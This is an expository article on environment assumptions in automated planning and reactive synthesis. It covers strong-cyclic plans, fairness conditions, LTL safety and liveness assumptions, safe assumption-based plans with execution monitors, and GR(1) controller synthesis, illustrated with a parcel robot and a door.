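# Environment assumptions in planning and robot control, and detecting when they fail

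## Why a plan's guarantee depends on assumptions about the environment

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program takes a description of what each action does and works out in advance how an agent can reach a goal. Reactive synthesis, a related part of computer science, automatically constructs a controller that meets a logical specification under every permitted behaviour of its environment. Both can provide a mathematical proof that the plan or controller will do its job, which is unusual in robotics. But the proof applies only to a model of the world. If a lock jams in a building whose model doesn't include jammed locks, the robot can get stuck even though the proof is still correct.

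In this literature, the environment is everything outside the agent's control that affects the outcome of a task, including doors, people, and the agent's own gripper when it slips. An environment assumption is a stated condition on the environment's behaviour under which a plan or controller works. The guarantee is what the plan or controller provably achieves if its assumptions hold. Planning research has always relied on such assumptions, but for a long time it left an important one informal, as the standard model of planning with uncertain actions shows.

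### Strong and strong-cyclic plans

That model is called FOND planning, for "fully observable non-deterministic". It consists of a finite set of states, an initial state, some goal states, and a set of actions. For each state s and each action a available in s, the model specifies a set next(s, a) of states that may follow, without assigning them probabilities. The environment determines which one follows, and the agent observes it before acting again. A solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. Because the environment determines the outcomes, one policy can produce many runs, some of them infinite.

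A strong plan is a policy that reaches the goal on every run the model allows. *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking* (Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso, 1998) described how to find such plans automatically. A strong plan never visits the same state twice, so it always takes fewer steps than there are states. Many ordinary tasks have no such plan. The *AI Planning* lecture slides by Nebel and Mattmüller (2014) give two examples. Hitting a coconut may leave it whole, and building a house of cards may end further from the goal than it began. In both, the agent may have to return to an earlier state, and no number of attempts is certain to be enough.

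A weaker requirement for tasks like these is that the policy be strong-cyclic, meaning that from every state it can lead to, it can still reach the goal. *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (Daniele, Traverso and Vardi, 1999) defines this notion in temporal logic. Under the definition in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003), executions always have a possibility of terminating, and those that terminate achieve the goal. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (Bonet and Geffner, 2019) explains that a strong plan succeeds even when an adversary chooses the outcomes of actions, while a strong-cyclic plan succeeds when nature chooses them.

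The plan "hit the coconut until it breaks" is strong-cyclic. The model has two states, whole and broken, and whenever the coconut is whole, the next blow can break it. But the model also allows a run in which the coconut stays whole forever. Someone who wants to eat the coconut needs it to break eventually, while the definition only requires that breaking it always remains possible.

### Fairness, the assumption behind retrying

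A strong-cyclic plan's guarantee depends on a fairness assumption, roughly that the environment does not prevent an outcome forever. In *Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis*, D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina (2018) observed that researchers had defined strong-cyclic plans formally but had mostly discussed the environments in which those plans succeed informally. The informal assumption was that if the agent performs an action infinitely often, every outcome of the action occurs infinitely often, and they showed that this is too weak.

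Their counterexample involves two coins. The agent wants both to show heads. It picks up both coins, flips the first, then flips the second, and repeats this until both show heads. This policy is strong-cyclic. Suppose that in odd rounds the first coin lands heads and the second tails, and in even rounds the reverse. Each coin lands heads and tails infinitely often, so the informal condition holds. But the agent never gets two heads, because the outcomes are coordinated, which the informal condition allows.

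The condition can be repaired by applying it state by state. If the agent performs an action infinitely often *in the same state*, then each outcome of that action must follow infinitely often from that state. In the coin example, the agent flips again and again from the state in which the first coin shows heads and the second is still in its hand, and it always gets tails. The run is therefore unfair under the repaired condition and is excluded. D'Ippolito and his co-authors proved that, for policies that choose one action per state, the strong-cyclic plans are exactly those that reach the goal on every run that is fair under the repaired condition.

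There are finitely many states, so a run that goes on forever without reaching the goal must visit some state infinitely often. Under a strong-cyclic policy, a path leads from that state to the goal. A fair run must take the first step of that path infinitely often, hence the second step too, and so on until it reaches the goal, so a fair run cannot go on forever without reaching it. If a policy is not strong-cyclic, it can reach some state from which no path leads to the goal, and a run can continue fairly from there without ever succeeding.

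Fairness can also mean that every outcome has a probability above zero, which is how Nebel and Mattmüller read it. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2020) compared the two readings in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning in Nondeterministic Domains*. For tasks that only require reaching a goal, the readings agree: a policy succeeds on all fair runs exactly when it succeeds with probability 1. For richer tasks they can differ. Suppose there are three places in a row, left, middle and right. The agent always returns to the middle from either end, and the environment decides which end comes next. The task is to be at the left end and then, two steps later, at the left end again. If the environment chooses by chance, this eventually happens with probability 1. If it strictly alternates between left and right, it is still fair in the state-by-state sense, but the agent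 never completes the task. The assumption that retries eventually succeed therefore has at least two exact meanings, and anyone relying on it for more than reaching a goal has to say which one they mean.

Whether fairness holds for an action depends on the environment. In *Strong-Cyclic Planning when Fairness is Not a Valid Assumption*, Camacho and McIlraith (2016) contrast a lift button, which will bring the lift if pressed enough times, with a lottery, where a chosen number may never come up. They also show that a planner that assumes fairness can produce odd plans. In their example, block A sits on block B, and the goal is to have A on the table. When the gripper tries to pick up a block, it may drop the block on the table. One strong-cyclic plan picks A up, puts it back on B, and repeats this until the gripper slips. This is a valid solution, but it reaches the goal only if the gripper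 slips. The sensible plan picks A up and puts it on the table, which works whether or not the gripper slips.

Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*, call it a critical limitation that existing planners leave their fairness assumptions implicit, because a modeller then cannot combine them. In their small example, action a leads from the start to one of two intermediate states, and action b leads from either of those to the goal or back to the start. Only one policy exists. If b is fair, the policy works whether or not a is fair. If a is fair and b is not, the policy can loop forever. A strong-cyclic planner, which treats every action as fair, returns the policy in either case and does not indicate that its success depends on b being fair. In their own planner, the modeller lists which actions are fair and under what conditions.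 *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) also makes the assumption explicit, by defining a solution as a policy whose fair runs all reach the goal.

### Outcomes the model leaves out

Strong plans need no fairness assumption, but they guarantee success only for the outcomes that the modeler listed in next(s, a). The sensible plan for block A is a strong plan, and it fails if A rolls off the table, because the model has no state in which A is on the floor. A strong-cyclic plan fails in the same way, even under fairness, because fairness only concerns outcomes that the model contains.

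*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) treats the planning model as an assumption about the environment. The assumption is that the environment responds as the model describes, as long as the agent applies actions only where their preconditions hold. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith, 2018) writes a planning problem as a single conditional. If the environment matches the initial state and the listed effects of actions, then the agent respects the preconditions and reaches the goal. When a plan also needs fairness, the "if" part includes that assumption too.

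If a modeller tries to include everything that might go wrong, there is usually no strong plan left, and a single irreversible mishap that the agent cannot avoid rules out a strong-cyclic plan as well. Fault-tolerant planning, which Jensen and colleagues introduced in 2004 and Camacho and McIlraith summarise, separates normal effects from faults and looks for plans that succeed if at most κ faults occur. This replaces the fairness assumption with a limit on the number of faults, and someone has to know or guess κ beforehand. Some omission seems unavoidable in any model that a planner can use, but the modeller can choose whether to write down the conditions on which the plan's guarantee depends.

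### Temporal logic, safety and liveness

The usual language for writing such conditions down is linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes infinite sequences of states. Besides the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", it has operators that refer to time, and three of them do most of the work here:

- G p: p holds now and at every later step ("always").
- F p: p holds now or at some later step ("eventually").
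- X p: p holds at the next step.

The operators can be combined. G F p means that at every point p holds now or later, so p holds infinitely often. Aminof and his co-authors' 2018 paper gives a typical assumption about physical space, that a robot in Room 1 that takes the move action will be in Room 1 or Room 4 one step later. In LTL this is G((room1 ∧ move) → X(room1 ∨ room4)). LTL can also express state-by-state fairness, which requires G F(s ∧ a) → G F(s ∧ a ∧ X s′) for every state s, action a and possible successor s′.

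The first formula is a safety property, which Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, define as one that an infinite run satisfies exactly when every finite beginning of the run does. A run that breaks this formula therefore does so within a finite number of steps, here by a single move from Room 1 into, say, Room 2. The second formula, fairness, is a liveness property, which Tripakis (2019), in his lecture slides *Safety and Liveness*, defines as one that every finite run can be continued to satisfy. For example, however many blows the coconut has survived, the next may break it. Some properties are neither, but every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property, by a theorem that Tripakis credits to Alpern and Schneider (1985) among others.

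A plan whose model omits a possible outcome relies on a false safety assumption, and a plan that wrongly expects fairness relies on a false liveness assumption. A monitor, a program that reads observations during execution and reports violations, can detect a broken safety assumption if its observations include the relevant facts. It can't detect a broken liveness assumption, because no finite amount of observation can refute one.

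When the assumptions and the guarantee are both written in LTL, the full claim about a plan has the form *assumptions → guarantee*. Not every formula can serve as an assumption. Aminof and his co-authors (2018) require that the environment have some way of behaving that makes the formula true whatever the agent does. They point out that "the agent eventually performs this action" does not qualify, because the agent may never perform it.

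### Assume-guarantee reasoning about programs

Computer scientists arrived at this form well before planners did, while working on programs that run concurrently, where each program is part of the others' environment. In *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, Misra and Chandy (1981) considered processes that communicate only by messages. They specified each process by a pair of assertions, like the pre- and postconditions in ordinary program proofs.

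Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, addressed the harder case of programs that share memory and can overwrite each other's data. Jones added two conditions to a program's specification. The rely-condition records the interference that the developer may assume from other programs, and the guarantee-condition limits the interference that the program itself may cause. Both relate the state before a step to the state after it. Under earlier methods, a developer proved each finished component correct in isolation and then checked that the proofs did not interfere with one another. A wrong assumption could therefore be discovered after all the work that relied on it was done, so Jones wanted the assumptions written down at the start.

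In temporal logic the form became simpler still. Lamport's note on *Composing Specifications* (1993), a paper he wrote with Abadi, gives the specification as "E implies M", where E is what one assumes of the environment and M is what the system guarantees. This form has a flaw, which Lamport acknowledges in the same note. Suppose the system breaks M at step 3 and the environment breaks E at step 10. E is false over the whole run, so "E implies M" is true, and the run satisfies the specification even though the system failed first. In *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), Abadi and Lamport adopted a stronger condition, which requires M to hold for the first n + 1 states whenever E holds for the first n.

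Abadi and Lamport's 1994 paper also shows why liveness assumptions need more care than safety assumptions. In its example, two processes own one variable each, c and d. Both variables start at 0, and each process keeps copying the other's variable into its own. The first process guarantees that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and the second guarantees that d is always 0 if c is. Together they keep both variables at 0, because whichever process changed its variable first would break its guarantee before its assumption had failed. If "is always 0" is replaced with "is eventually 1", each process still meets its conditional specification, since it will copy a 1 if one appears, but together they stay at 0 forever. Violating "eventually 1" is what Abadi and Lamport call a sin of omission. It happens at no particular instant, so the argument about which process broke its guarantee first does not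 apply.

The same form has since spread to engineering more broadly. Incer Romeo (2022), in *The Algebra of Contracts*, describes assume-guarantee contracts for manufacturers who have to fit together subsystems from many suppliers. Each contract states the assumptions about a component's environment and what the component must deliver when they hold.

### A robot, two rooms and a door

For example, suppose a robot carries parcels from room A to room B and goes back for more, indefinitely. The only route between the rooms is a doorway whose door the robot does not control. At each step, the door first opens, closes or stays as it is. The robot sees the result and then either stays put or moves one place along the line A, doorway, B. It can enter or leave the doorway only when the door is open. It starts in A, and it must never be in the doorway with the door closed.

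The designer makes two assumptions about the door:

- Assumption 1: G(inDoorway → X open). Whenever the robot is in the doorway, the door is open at the next step.
- Assumption 2: G F open. The door is open infinitely often.

The guarantee is G(inDoorway → open) ∧ G F inA ∧ G F inB, which is to say that the robot is never in the doorway with the door closed and that it keeps visiting both rooms. Assumption 1 is a safety assumption, and in a real building it might describe a working sensor that holds the door while something stands in it. Assumption 2 is a liveness assumption. Both pass the test for environment assumptions, since a door that simply stays open satisfies them whatever the robot does. (Specifications of this shape fall within GR(1), a fragment of LTL for which synthesis is comparatively cheap.)

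Under both assumptions, the robot can use a simple controller that moves it one place towards the room due next whenever the door is open, and otherwise makes it wait. Assumption 2 ensures that the door eventually opens while the robot waits in A, and the robot then steps into the doorway. Assumption 1 ensures that the door is open at the following step, so the robot moves into B after a single step in the doorway, during which the door was open. The return trip works the same way. Because Assumption 2 does not limit how long the robot may wait, the guarantee does not include a deadline for deliveries.

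Without Assumption 1, no controller can guarantee that the robot does its job. For example, the door could stay open while the robot is in a room, close as soon as the robot has spent a step in the doorway, and open again one step later. Assumption 2 still holds because the door is open infinitely often. But if the robot ever enters the doorway, at the next step it is there with the door closed and no way to leave, and if it never enters, B gets no parcels.

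If we drop Assumption 2 instead, the door may stay closed from the first step. In that case the robot never enters the doorway, so Assumption 1 is never tested and the safety half of the guarantee holds. But the robot stays in room A forever and delivers nothing.

A conventional planning model could contain both assumptions without anyone having written them down. Suppose waiting beside a closed door has two outcomes: the door opens, or it stays closed. "Wait until it opens, then go through" is then a strong-cyclic plan, and the fairness assumption built into the planner serves as Assumption 2. Assumption 1 would take the form of a missing outcome. If the modeller never entered "the door closes on the robot" as a possible result of standing in the doorway, the planner returns a plan and a proof. With that outcome included, the planner reports that no strong-cyclic plan exists, because retrying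 cannot undo it.

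## Planning under stated assumptions when the agent cannot see everything

The parcel robot sees the door before every move, but most real robots see less. A gripper without a touch sensor may close on nothing without detecting it, and a robot in room A usually cannot tell whether someone has left a trolley across a corridor two rooms away. Researchers call this partial observability, and it causes problems in both planning and execution. During planning, the program has to find actions that work in every situation the agent might be in, which takes a lot of computation. An assumption about the environment can reduce the number of situations, but during execution an agent that sees too little may not notice that the assumption has failed.

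*Generating Safe Assumption-Based Plans for Partially Observable, Nondeterministic Domains* (Albore and Bertoli, 2004) addresses both problems, using a simple language for assumptions. *Safe LTL Assumption-Based Planning* (Albore and Bertoli, 2006) replaces that language with LTL, so that a modeller can also describe how the environment behaves over time. Its method builds on an older way of representing what an agent does not know.

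### Belief states

A belief state is the set of all states that the agent might be in, given what it has done and observed so far. *Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning* (Bonet and Geffner, 2011) gives the usual definitions. The agent knows a fact if it holds in every state of the belief. An action is available only if its preconditions hold in every state of the belief, and performing it replaces each state with the states that can result from it. Sensing splits the belief into groups of states that would produce the same observation, and the agent learns which group it is in. In the paper's two-state example, p holds in both states and q in only one. A sensor that reports whether q is true whenever p holds splits this belief into two beliefs of one state each.

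The solution to such a problem is a conditional plan, a tree of actions that branches on what the agent observes. *Strong Planning under Partial Observability* (Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues, 2006) builds these trees with an and-or search over beliefs. The planner chooses the actions, so it needs only one good action at each belief (the "or"). The environment determines what the agent observes, so the plan must work for every possible observation (the "and").

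Planning over beliefs is hard because a model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible beliefs. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million states, and the number of beliefs over those states has more than 300,000 digits. Storing a belief as a logical formula instead of a list of states helps somewhat, but in the worst case, deciding whether a conditional plan exists still takes doubly exponential time.

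### How an assumption narrows the search

Albore and Bertoli's planner searches forward from the initial belief, stores sets of states symbolically, and uses an LTL assumption to constrain which behaviours it has to plan for. A search like this has to remember how much of the assumption is still outstanding, because two runs can arrive at the same state with different histories. A standard device for this is formula progression, which rewrites the formula after each state of a run into a formula about the rest of the run:

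- A plain fact p becomes "true" or "false", depending on the state.
- X ψ becomes ψ.
- G ψ becomes "ψ, rewritten for this state, and G ψ".
- F ψ becomes "ψ, rewritten for this state, or F ψ".

If the formula turns into "false", the run has broken the assumption and the planner can discard it.

Suppose the parcel robot starts in room A with a parcel on the floor beside it, and has to get the parcel to room B. The door stays open this time. When the robot grips the parcel, either it ends up holding it or the gripper slips and the parcel stays where it was, and the robot cannot feel the difference. There is a scale in room A on which the robot can weigh itself. Gripping requires an empty gripper and carrying requires a full one. Let *slipped* be true only in the state just after a failed grip. The designer assumes that the gripper slips at most once:

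G(slipped → X G ¬slipped)

This is the limit of κ faults from fault-tolerant planning, with κ = 1, written in LTL. The search then goes as follows.

1. The initial belief contains one state, with the parcel on the floor and the whole assumption outstanding.
2. The robot grips. The belief now contains two states. In one the robot holds the parcel and the whole assumption is still outstanding. In the other the parcel is on the floor and the outstanding part is G ¬slipped, since the gripper has used up its one slip. Both are consistent with the assumption, so the planner keeps both. Neither carrying nor gripping again is available, because the robot doesn't know whether its gripper is full.
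3. The robot weighs itself. The reading splits the belief in two, and the planner needs a plan for each half.
4. If the reading is heavy, the robot holds the parcel and carries it to B.
5. If the reading is light, the robot grips again. The model allows another slip, but a slip here turns G ¬slipped into "false", so the planner discards that outcome. One state is left, in which the robot holds the parcel, and it carries the parcel to B.

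The conditional plan is therefore "grip and weigh; if heavy, carry; if light, grip again and carry". Without the assumption, this task has no strong plan, since the gripper might slip every time. In larger problems, a strong plan may exist but take too much computation to find, so the assumption mainly saves time. In Albore and Bertoli's experiments, LTL assumptions made plan generation much more efficient.

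The gripper assumption is a safety assumption, so one bad outcome is enough to rule out a run. A liveness assumption such as G F open never progresses to "false", so it prunes no run before the run ends, and the planner needs a convention for judging it when a finite plan ends. Bauer and Haslum describe the most common one in planning, which treats the last state as repeating forever. They note that it suits classical planning, where only the agent's actions change the world. It fits environment assumptions less well, because a planner that applied it to G F open would rule out every run that ends at a closed door as a violation, even though the door might open a minute later. The planner could then accept a plan in which the robot looks at the door once, finds it closed and gives up.

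### Safe plans

Suppose the robot carries out its plan, gets a light reading, and grips for the second time. According to the plan, it now holds the parcel. In fact, either it holds the parcel, or the gripper has slipped again and the assumption is false. The robot's sensors give the same readings in both cases.

A monitor that follows the robot's actions and observations can't establish whether the robot holds the parcel either. It can use a model of the system to infer hidden facts, as the monitors of Cimatti et al. (2019) do. But if the model includes the assumption about the gripper, the monitor will infer that the robot holds the parcel and will never detect a second slip. If the model leaves the assumption out, the monitor can't rule out either possibility.

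If the robot ignores the problem, on some runs it will arrive in B without the parcel and finish the plan as if it had succeeded. Alternatively, it could stop and replan whenever a dangerous failure is possible. Albore and Bertoli argue that execution has to take every such possible failure into account, so the robot replans after every second grip, even when it has the parcel. If the gripper slips on one attempt in ten, nine out of ten of these replans are useless. Replanning is as hard as the original planning, so this could easily cancel out what the assumption saved.

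Albore and Bertoli's solution is to look for a different plan. Their 2004 paper defines a safe plan as one that succeeds whenever the assumption holds, and whose execution lets a suitable monitor detect any failure of the assumption that endangers success. Other failures may go unnoticed. For example, if the designer had also assumed that a corridor the plan doesn't use stays clear, the monitor wouldn't need to detect that it was blocked. In the 2006 version, the monitor must always be able to determine whether the environment is behaving in a way the plan provides for.

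Whether a failure can be traced depends on the actions in the plan. The parcel robot needs only one more action, which is to weigh itself again after the second grip. If the reading is heavy, everything is going as planned and the robot carries the parcel to B. It replans only if the reading is light, which means that the gripper has slipped twice.

An ordinary planner would never include the second weighing, because under the assumption the reading can only be heavy, so the action takes time and yields no information. Safety therefore has to be an extra constraint on the search. The planner can check this constraint by keeping two beliefs, one that uses the assumption and a larger one that doesn't. Observations must distinguish the states that appear only in the larger belief from those in the smaller one before those extra states can lead to harm. After the second grip, the belief with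 the assumption contains only "held", while the belief without it contains "held" and "on the floor". A heavy reading makes the two beliefs equal again.

Sometimes no action will do this. If there were no scale and the designer assumed the gripper never slips, "grip, then carry" would succeed under the assumption, but no plan would be safe.

Albore and Bertoli compared safe and unsafe planning experimentally in 2004 and concluded that safe plans kept replanning to a minimum while planning stayed efficient. With LTL assumptions, they also found that requiring safety prevented useless and computationally demanding replanning, and they saw no significant effect on the computation needed to generate plans. Whether safety is worth requiring probably depends on how much effort sensing takes. A second visit to the scale takes little effort compared with a new doubly exponential search, but if the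 only informative action were to drive to another building, replanning now and then might be better.

### Letting the planner choose what to assume

In this scheme a person supplies the assumption. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (2013), Davis-Mendelow, Baier and McIlraith let the planner choose it. Their agent must commit to a plan in advance and cannot sense anything while acting. The cautious method for such an agent is conformant planning, which looks for a single sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible initial state. In their example, someone at the office wants to go home and doesn't know whether the subway is running. Every conformant plan has the person walk home. The sensible plan is to assume the subway is running, walk to station A, take the subway to station B and walk the rest of the way.

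The modeller supplies a set U of facts that the planner may make assumptions about. The planner returns a sequence of actions and a sequence of formulas over U, one for each state the plan passes through. For the subway plan, the formulas are "true", "subwayRunning", "true" and "true", so the only assumption is that the subway is running when the traveller is at station A. The two sequences form a solution if at least one run conforms to the formulas and every such run can be completed and reaches the goal. Requiring at least one conforming run excludes contradictory assumptions, under which any sequence of actions would qualify.

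Planning under stated assumptions doesn't exclude assumptions that are merely convenient. Davis-Mendelow and colleagues point out that a planner might even assume that the goal already holds. By default, their program, A0, makes no assumptions about facts that appear in the goal. The modeller can also assign each assumption a cost. On a rainy day, for instance, assuming that the subway is running should have a lower cost than assuming that the road is dry enough for a bicycle.

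They also determined how much assumptions can reduce the difficulty of planning. If U contains none of the uncertain facts, deciding whether a plan exists is as hard as conformant planning, which is EXPSPACE-complete (it may need an exponential amount of memory). If U contains all of them, the planner can guess an initial state and plan from there. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, the same as classical planning, in which the agent knows the initial state and every action has one certain result.

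That guess commits the agent to far more than it needs, and A0 tries to assume less. Davis-Mendelow and colleagues compared the two methods on adapted competition problems. The logistics problems have trucks with unknown fuel levels and unknown road connections. In the storage problems any depot may turn out to be unavailable, and since possibly none is available, there is no conformant plan. The keys problem asks the planner to reason about several locks whose keys could be in several places. Four of their results show the range:

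| Problem | A0 | Guessing the whole initial state |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics 4 | 0.2 s, length 42, 2 assumptions | 0.43 s, length 128, 92 assumptions |
| Storage 4 | 1.8 s, length 33, 4 assumptions | 125 s, length 49, 4 assumptions |
| Storage 10 | 3.4 s, length 59, 3 assumptions | no plan within 30 minutes |
| Keys 3 | 37 s, length 13, 3 assumptions | 0.04 s, length 23, 13 assumptions |

A0 usually assumes less, but it isn't always faster. On the next larger keys problem, it produced nothing, while guessing took about five seconds.

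The costs also matter, at least with some planners. A0 translates its problem and passes it to an existing classical planner. Davis-Mendelow and colleagues tried a planner called LAMA on a coin-collecting problem. When an assumption cost ten times as much as an ordinary action, they got a plan of length 31 with no assumptions. When the costs were equal, they got a plan of length 8 that relied on five assumptions. With another planner, Metric-FF, the number of assumptions was the same at every cost. I think the weak point of the approach is that the planner selects assumptions because they make a plan easy to find or lower its cost, and only U and the costs connect them with what is likely to be true.

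Calvo and Baier, in *Assumption-Based Planning with Sensing via Contingent Planning*, later extended the method to agents that can sense while they act.

### Assuming the convenient thing and replanning

An agent that can sense can also make a convenient assumption, act on it until it observes whether the assumption is true, and replan if it is false. Robots crossing unknown terrain do this when they treat every unexplored cell of the map as free of obstacles. Bonet and Geffner built a general planner on this idea, the K-planner, and identified conditions that guarantee it succeeds.

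The K-planner converts each sensor into two imaginary actions. Suppose a sensor reports whether L is true whenever C holds. One imaginary action makes L known to be true and the other makes it known to be false. Both require that the agent know C and not yet know whether L is true. A classical planner can then use these actions like any others. In one of Bonet and Geffner's examples, an agent must pick up an object that could be in any of n places, and it can detect the object only from the same place. The classical planner might return "go to place 4, assume the object is there, pick it up". The agent follows this plan only up to the first observation, so it goes to place 4 and looks. Then it plans again with what it has learned, and either picks the object up or tries somewhere else.

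Each time the agent follows one of these partial plans, it either reaches the goal or learns at least one new fact. There are finitely many facts, and in the problems the K-planner handles, the agent never loses track of one it has learned, so it can be wrong only finitely often. Bonet and Geffner prove that the agent always reaches the goal if two further conditions hold. The problem must be "simple", which means that actions are deterministic, the constraints describing the uncertainty never change, and hidden facts don't influence the effects of actions (though they may be preconditions). The state space must also be connected, meaning the agent can get from any reachable state to any other.

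In tests, the K-planner solved 462 of 545 problems. One problem had 18 balls of four possible colours on a 9 × 9 grid, which gives more than 10⁴⁵ possible initial states. A conditional plan with a branch for every case would be far too large to write down, but the K-planner only has to handle the case it meets. However, it has to plan many times. In a domain where the agent crosses a grid with doors in partly unknown positions, it averaged 85 calls to the classical planner and about 133 steps per solved problem.

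The K-planner needs no separate monitor because the agent always observes whether an assumption holds before taking any action that depends on it. Its plans resemble safe plans in this respect. But its assumptions are narrower than those of Albore and Bertoli, because they concern only hidden facts that the agent is about to observe. This excludes assumptions such as "the gripper slips at most once". The K-planner also assumes, without stating it, that only the agent changes the world. If someone closes a door after the agent has seen it open, the agent still treats it as open, and the proof no longer applies.

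### What the agent can still count on after a failure

Suppose the traveller reaches station A and the subway isn't running. In the model, boarding then has no effect, so the traveller is still at station A and can't take the next action, walking home from station B. Davis-Mendelow and colleagues' guarantee covers only runs that conform to the assumptions, so it doesn't apply here. But the plan does record each assumption with the moment when it is needed, which they point out helps with monitoring and repairing the plan.

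A safe plan offers more, since the monitor will detect the failure if it endangers success. But the definition doesn't require that the goal still be achievable by then. The robot can replan if a second slip leaves the parcel on the floor, but if the slip smashes the parcel, no new plan will help, even though the monitor reports the failure correctly.

The K-planner's guarantee holds no matter how many guesses are wrong, as long as the agent can always go back. Bonet and Geffner acknowledge that optimism is a poor policy when the agent cannot go back. A robot that assumes its charger is behind a one-way door will go through to look, and will be stuck there if the charger is elsewhere.

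*Interleaving Execution and Planning for Nondeterministic, Partially Observable Domains* (Bertoli, Cimatti and Traverso, 2004) presents a method for alternating between planning and acting that is guaranteed to end, either at the goal or when the system detects that it can no longer be sure of making progress. The guarantee would not keep the robot from getting trapped behind the one-way door, but the robot would at least stop and report the problem.

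To keep a robot from taking an irreversible step on a false assumption, the planner has to consider the possibility of failure while the assumption still looks true. Nourbakhsh and Genesereth (1996), in *Assumptive Planning and Execution*, built this into a robot architecture. They required that the robot never believe it has solved a problem when it hasn't, and that it never take a step that makes the problem unsolvable. One of their robots, Dervish, used this architecture to win the 1994 AAAI National Robot Competition, despite unreliable sensors and an incomplete description of its surroundings. However, the second requirement can rule out plans that would have worked. Suppose a robot assumes that its charger is behind a one-way door. It won't go through unless it could still reach a charger if the assumption were false, even when the charger is in fact behind the door.

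## Synthesizing a robot controller from assumptions and goals

Most of the planners described so far look for plans that end once a goal is reached. Reactive synthesis constructs controllers for tasks that never end, such as the parcel robot's. The methods in this section again assume that the controller can observe everything relevant, including the state of the door.

### Synthesis as a game

The usual approach treats synthesis as a game between the controller and an adversarial environment, so that the controller has to handle every behaviour the assumptions allow. The designer divides the variables into inputs, which the environment sets, and outputs, which the controller sets. In the parcel example, *open* is an input and the robot's location is an output. At each step the environment sets the inputs, and the controller then sets the outputs in response. Repeating this forever produces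 an infinite run, and the controller wins if the run satisfies the specification. A specification is realizable if the controller has a strategy that wins against every sequence of inputs. If it has none, the environment has a counterstrategy, which is a way of behaving that defeats every controller.

A specification can be free of contradictions and still be unrealizable. Pnueli (2006) pointed out in *Synthesis of Designs* that some specifications require clairvoyance. For example, a robot might have to switch on a lamp exactly one step before a door opens. For every sequence of door movements there is a sequence of lamp signals that fits, but no controller can produce it, because the controller would have to know what the door will do next.

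*On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) studied synthesis from full LTL, which takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The first exponential comes from translating the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts or rejects infinite runs. The second comes from making that automaton deterministic. When n is 10, 2^(2ⁿ) has more than 300 digits. According to *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011), the doubly exponential complexity gave synthesis a reputation as "hopelessly intractable" and discouraged many practitioners from trying it.

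### The GR(1) form

Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar found a way around this cost in 2006, and Bloem and colleagues' paper is the extended account of their method. It restricts specifications to a fragment of LTL called GR(1), for "Generalized Reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) specification has three kinds of condition on each side:

(Iₑ ∧ G Sₑ ∧ G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (Iₛ ∧ G Sₛ ∧ G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F gₙ)

The left side contains the assumptions about the environment, and the right side contains the guarantees.

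- Iₑ and Iₛ are the initial parts. They restrict the values at the first step.
- Sₑ and Sₛ are the safety parts. They restrict how values change from one step to the next. Sₑ can refer to all current values and to the next inputs, but not to the next outputs, because the environment moves first. Sₛ can refer to the next inputs as well as the next outputs.
- The conditions aᵢ and gⱼ make up the liveness parts. They contain no temporal operators, and each must hold infinitely often.

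The doorway example fits this form as follows:

| Part | Door (assumptions) | Robot (guarantees) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | none | inA ∧ ¬inDoorway ∧ ¬inB |
| Safety | inDoorway → X open | X (exactly one of inA, inDoorway, inB) |
| Safety | | (inA → X ¬inB) ∧ (inB → X ¬inA) |
| Safety | | X ¬open → the robot's location stays the same |
| Safety | | X (inDoorway → open) |
| Liveness | open | inA |
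| Liveness | | inB |

The two entries for the door are Assumptions 1 and 2. Under its safety conditions, the robot must be in only one place at a time, must not jump between rooms, must stay where it is when the door is closed, and must not be in the doorway while the door is closed.

GR(1) can't express some requirements, such as that a condition must eventually become true and then stay true forever. Others can be expressed after some rewriting. For example, "every request eventually gets an answer" isn't in GR(1) form, but the designer can add a variable that is true while a request is waiting and require it to be false infinitely often. *Spectra* (2019), which describes a specification language built on GR(1), reports that GR(1) covers most of a well-known catalogue of LTL patterns.

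### Reading the safety parts step by step

As a plain implication, the formula has the flaw that Lamport acknowledged in "E implies M". A controller that fails first still satisfies the formula if the environment fails later. Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with two counters. At every step, the environment must increase x and the controller must increase y, but x can't go above 10 and y can't go above 5. The controller fails first, and the environment fails a few steps later. The implication is still true, so the specification counts as realizable.

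GR(1) tools therefore usually apply a stricter reading, which consists of three requirements:

1. If the inputs satisfy Iₑ at the start, the outputs satisfy Iₛ.
2. If Iₑ held at the start, the controller obeys Sₛ at every step up to which the environment has always obeyed Sₑ.
3. If Iₑ held and the environment obeys Sₑ forever, then G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ implies G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F gₙ.

This resembles the stronger condition that Abadi and Lamport adopted in 1995. The counter specification is unrealizable under it, but becomes realizable if y can go up to 10 and x only to 5, because the environment then fails first. In the game, the safety parts determine which moves are legal, and a player with no legal move loses. Only the liveness parts remain as a winning condition.

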